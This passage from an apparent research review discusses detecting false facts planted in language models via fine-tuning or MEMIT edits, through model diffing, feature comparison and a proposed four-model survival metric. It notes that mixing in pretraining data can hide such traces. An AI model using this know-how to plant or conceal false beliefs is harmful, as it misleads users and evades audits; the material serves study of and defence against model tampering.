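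This could help a company look for planted facts in a model it has downloaded, if it also has a clean earlier version to compare. But narrow fine-tuning may leave unusually obvious traces. Chen and colleagues cite work by Minder and others in which mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data largely removed such traces. Broad post-training after a fact is planted might do the same, even if the false fact remained in the model. Kassem and colleagues compared each model before and after the facts were planted, so their results don't show the effect of later training.

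### Diffing a model that was edited first

Very few studies compare the inside of an edited model before and after further training. Glass and colleagues did this for steering edits and found the edits almost intact in the weights. Cheng and colleagues compared activations after editing and after fine-tuning, but their published figures are unreliable.

*Circuit-Diff* (2026) comes close to what such a study would need, although it did not train the models further after editing them. Friedman and Song used MEMIT to edit one fact at a time in Gemma 2 2B, such as moving the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome, and compared the features involved in the answer before and after. Over 500 edits, most features changed at least slightly. After the researchers discarded changes no larger than those on prompts about unedited facts, 14.0% of the features involved in the edited model's answers had become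 more active, and 3.2% of those involved in the original model's answers had become less active. Setting groups of these features to new values in the unedited model moved its answer in the expected direction. However, the feature dictionary came from the unedited model and described the edited one less well on prompts about the edited facts.

Extending this to survival would take four models: the original (A), the edited one (B), and versions of each after the same post-training (A′ and B′). If h is the activation vector at the edited layer when the subject comes up, the share of the edit's effect that remains there is

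⟨h_B′ − h_A′, h_B − h_A⟩ / ‖h_B − h_A‖²

A value near 1 would mean that the layer still produces the edited fact's signal. If the model still gave a different answer, later layers must be overriding that signal or using it differently, so the edit would be rerouted. A value near 0 would mean that the signal is gone, either because training erased the edit from the weights or because the subject now produces a different key. Feeding the old key into the new matrix would distinguish these two cases. The test also needs the unedited pair, because comparing only B with B′ would not separate the loss of the edit from the other effects of post-training.
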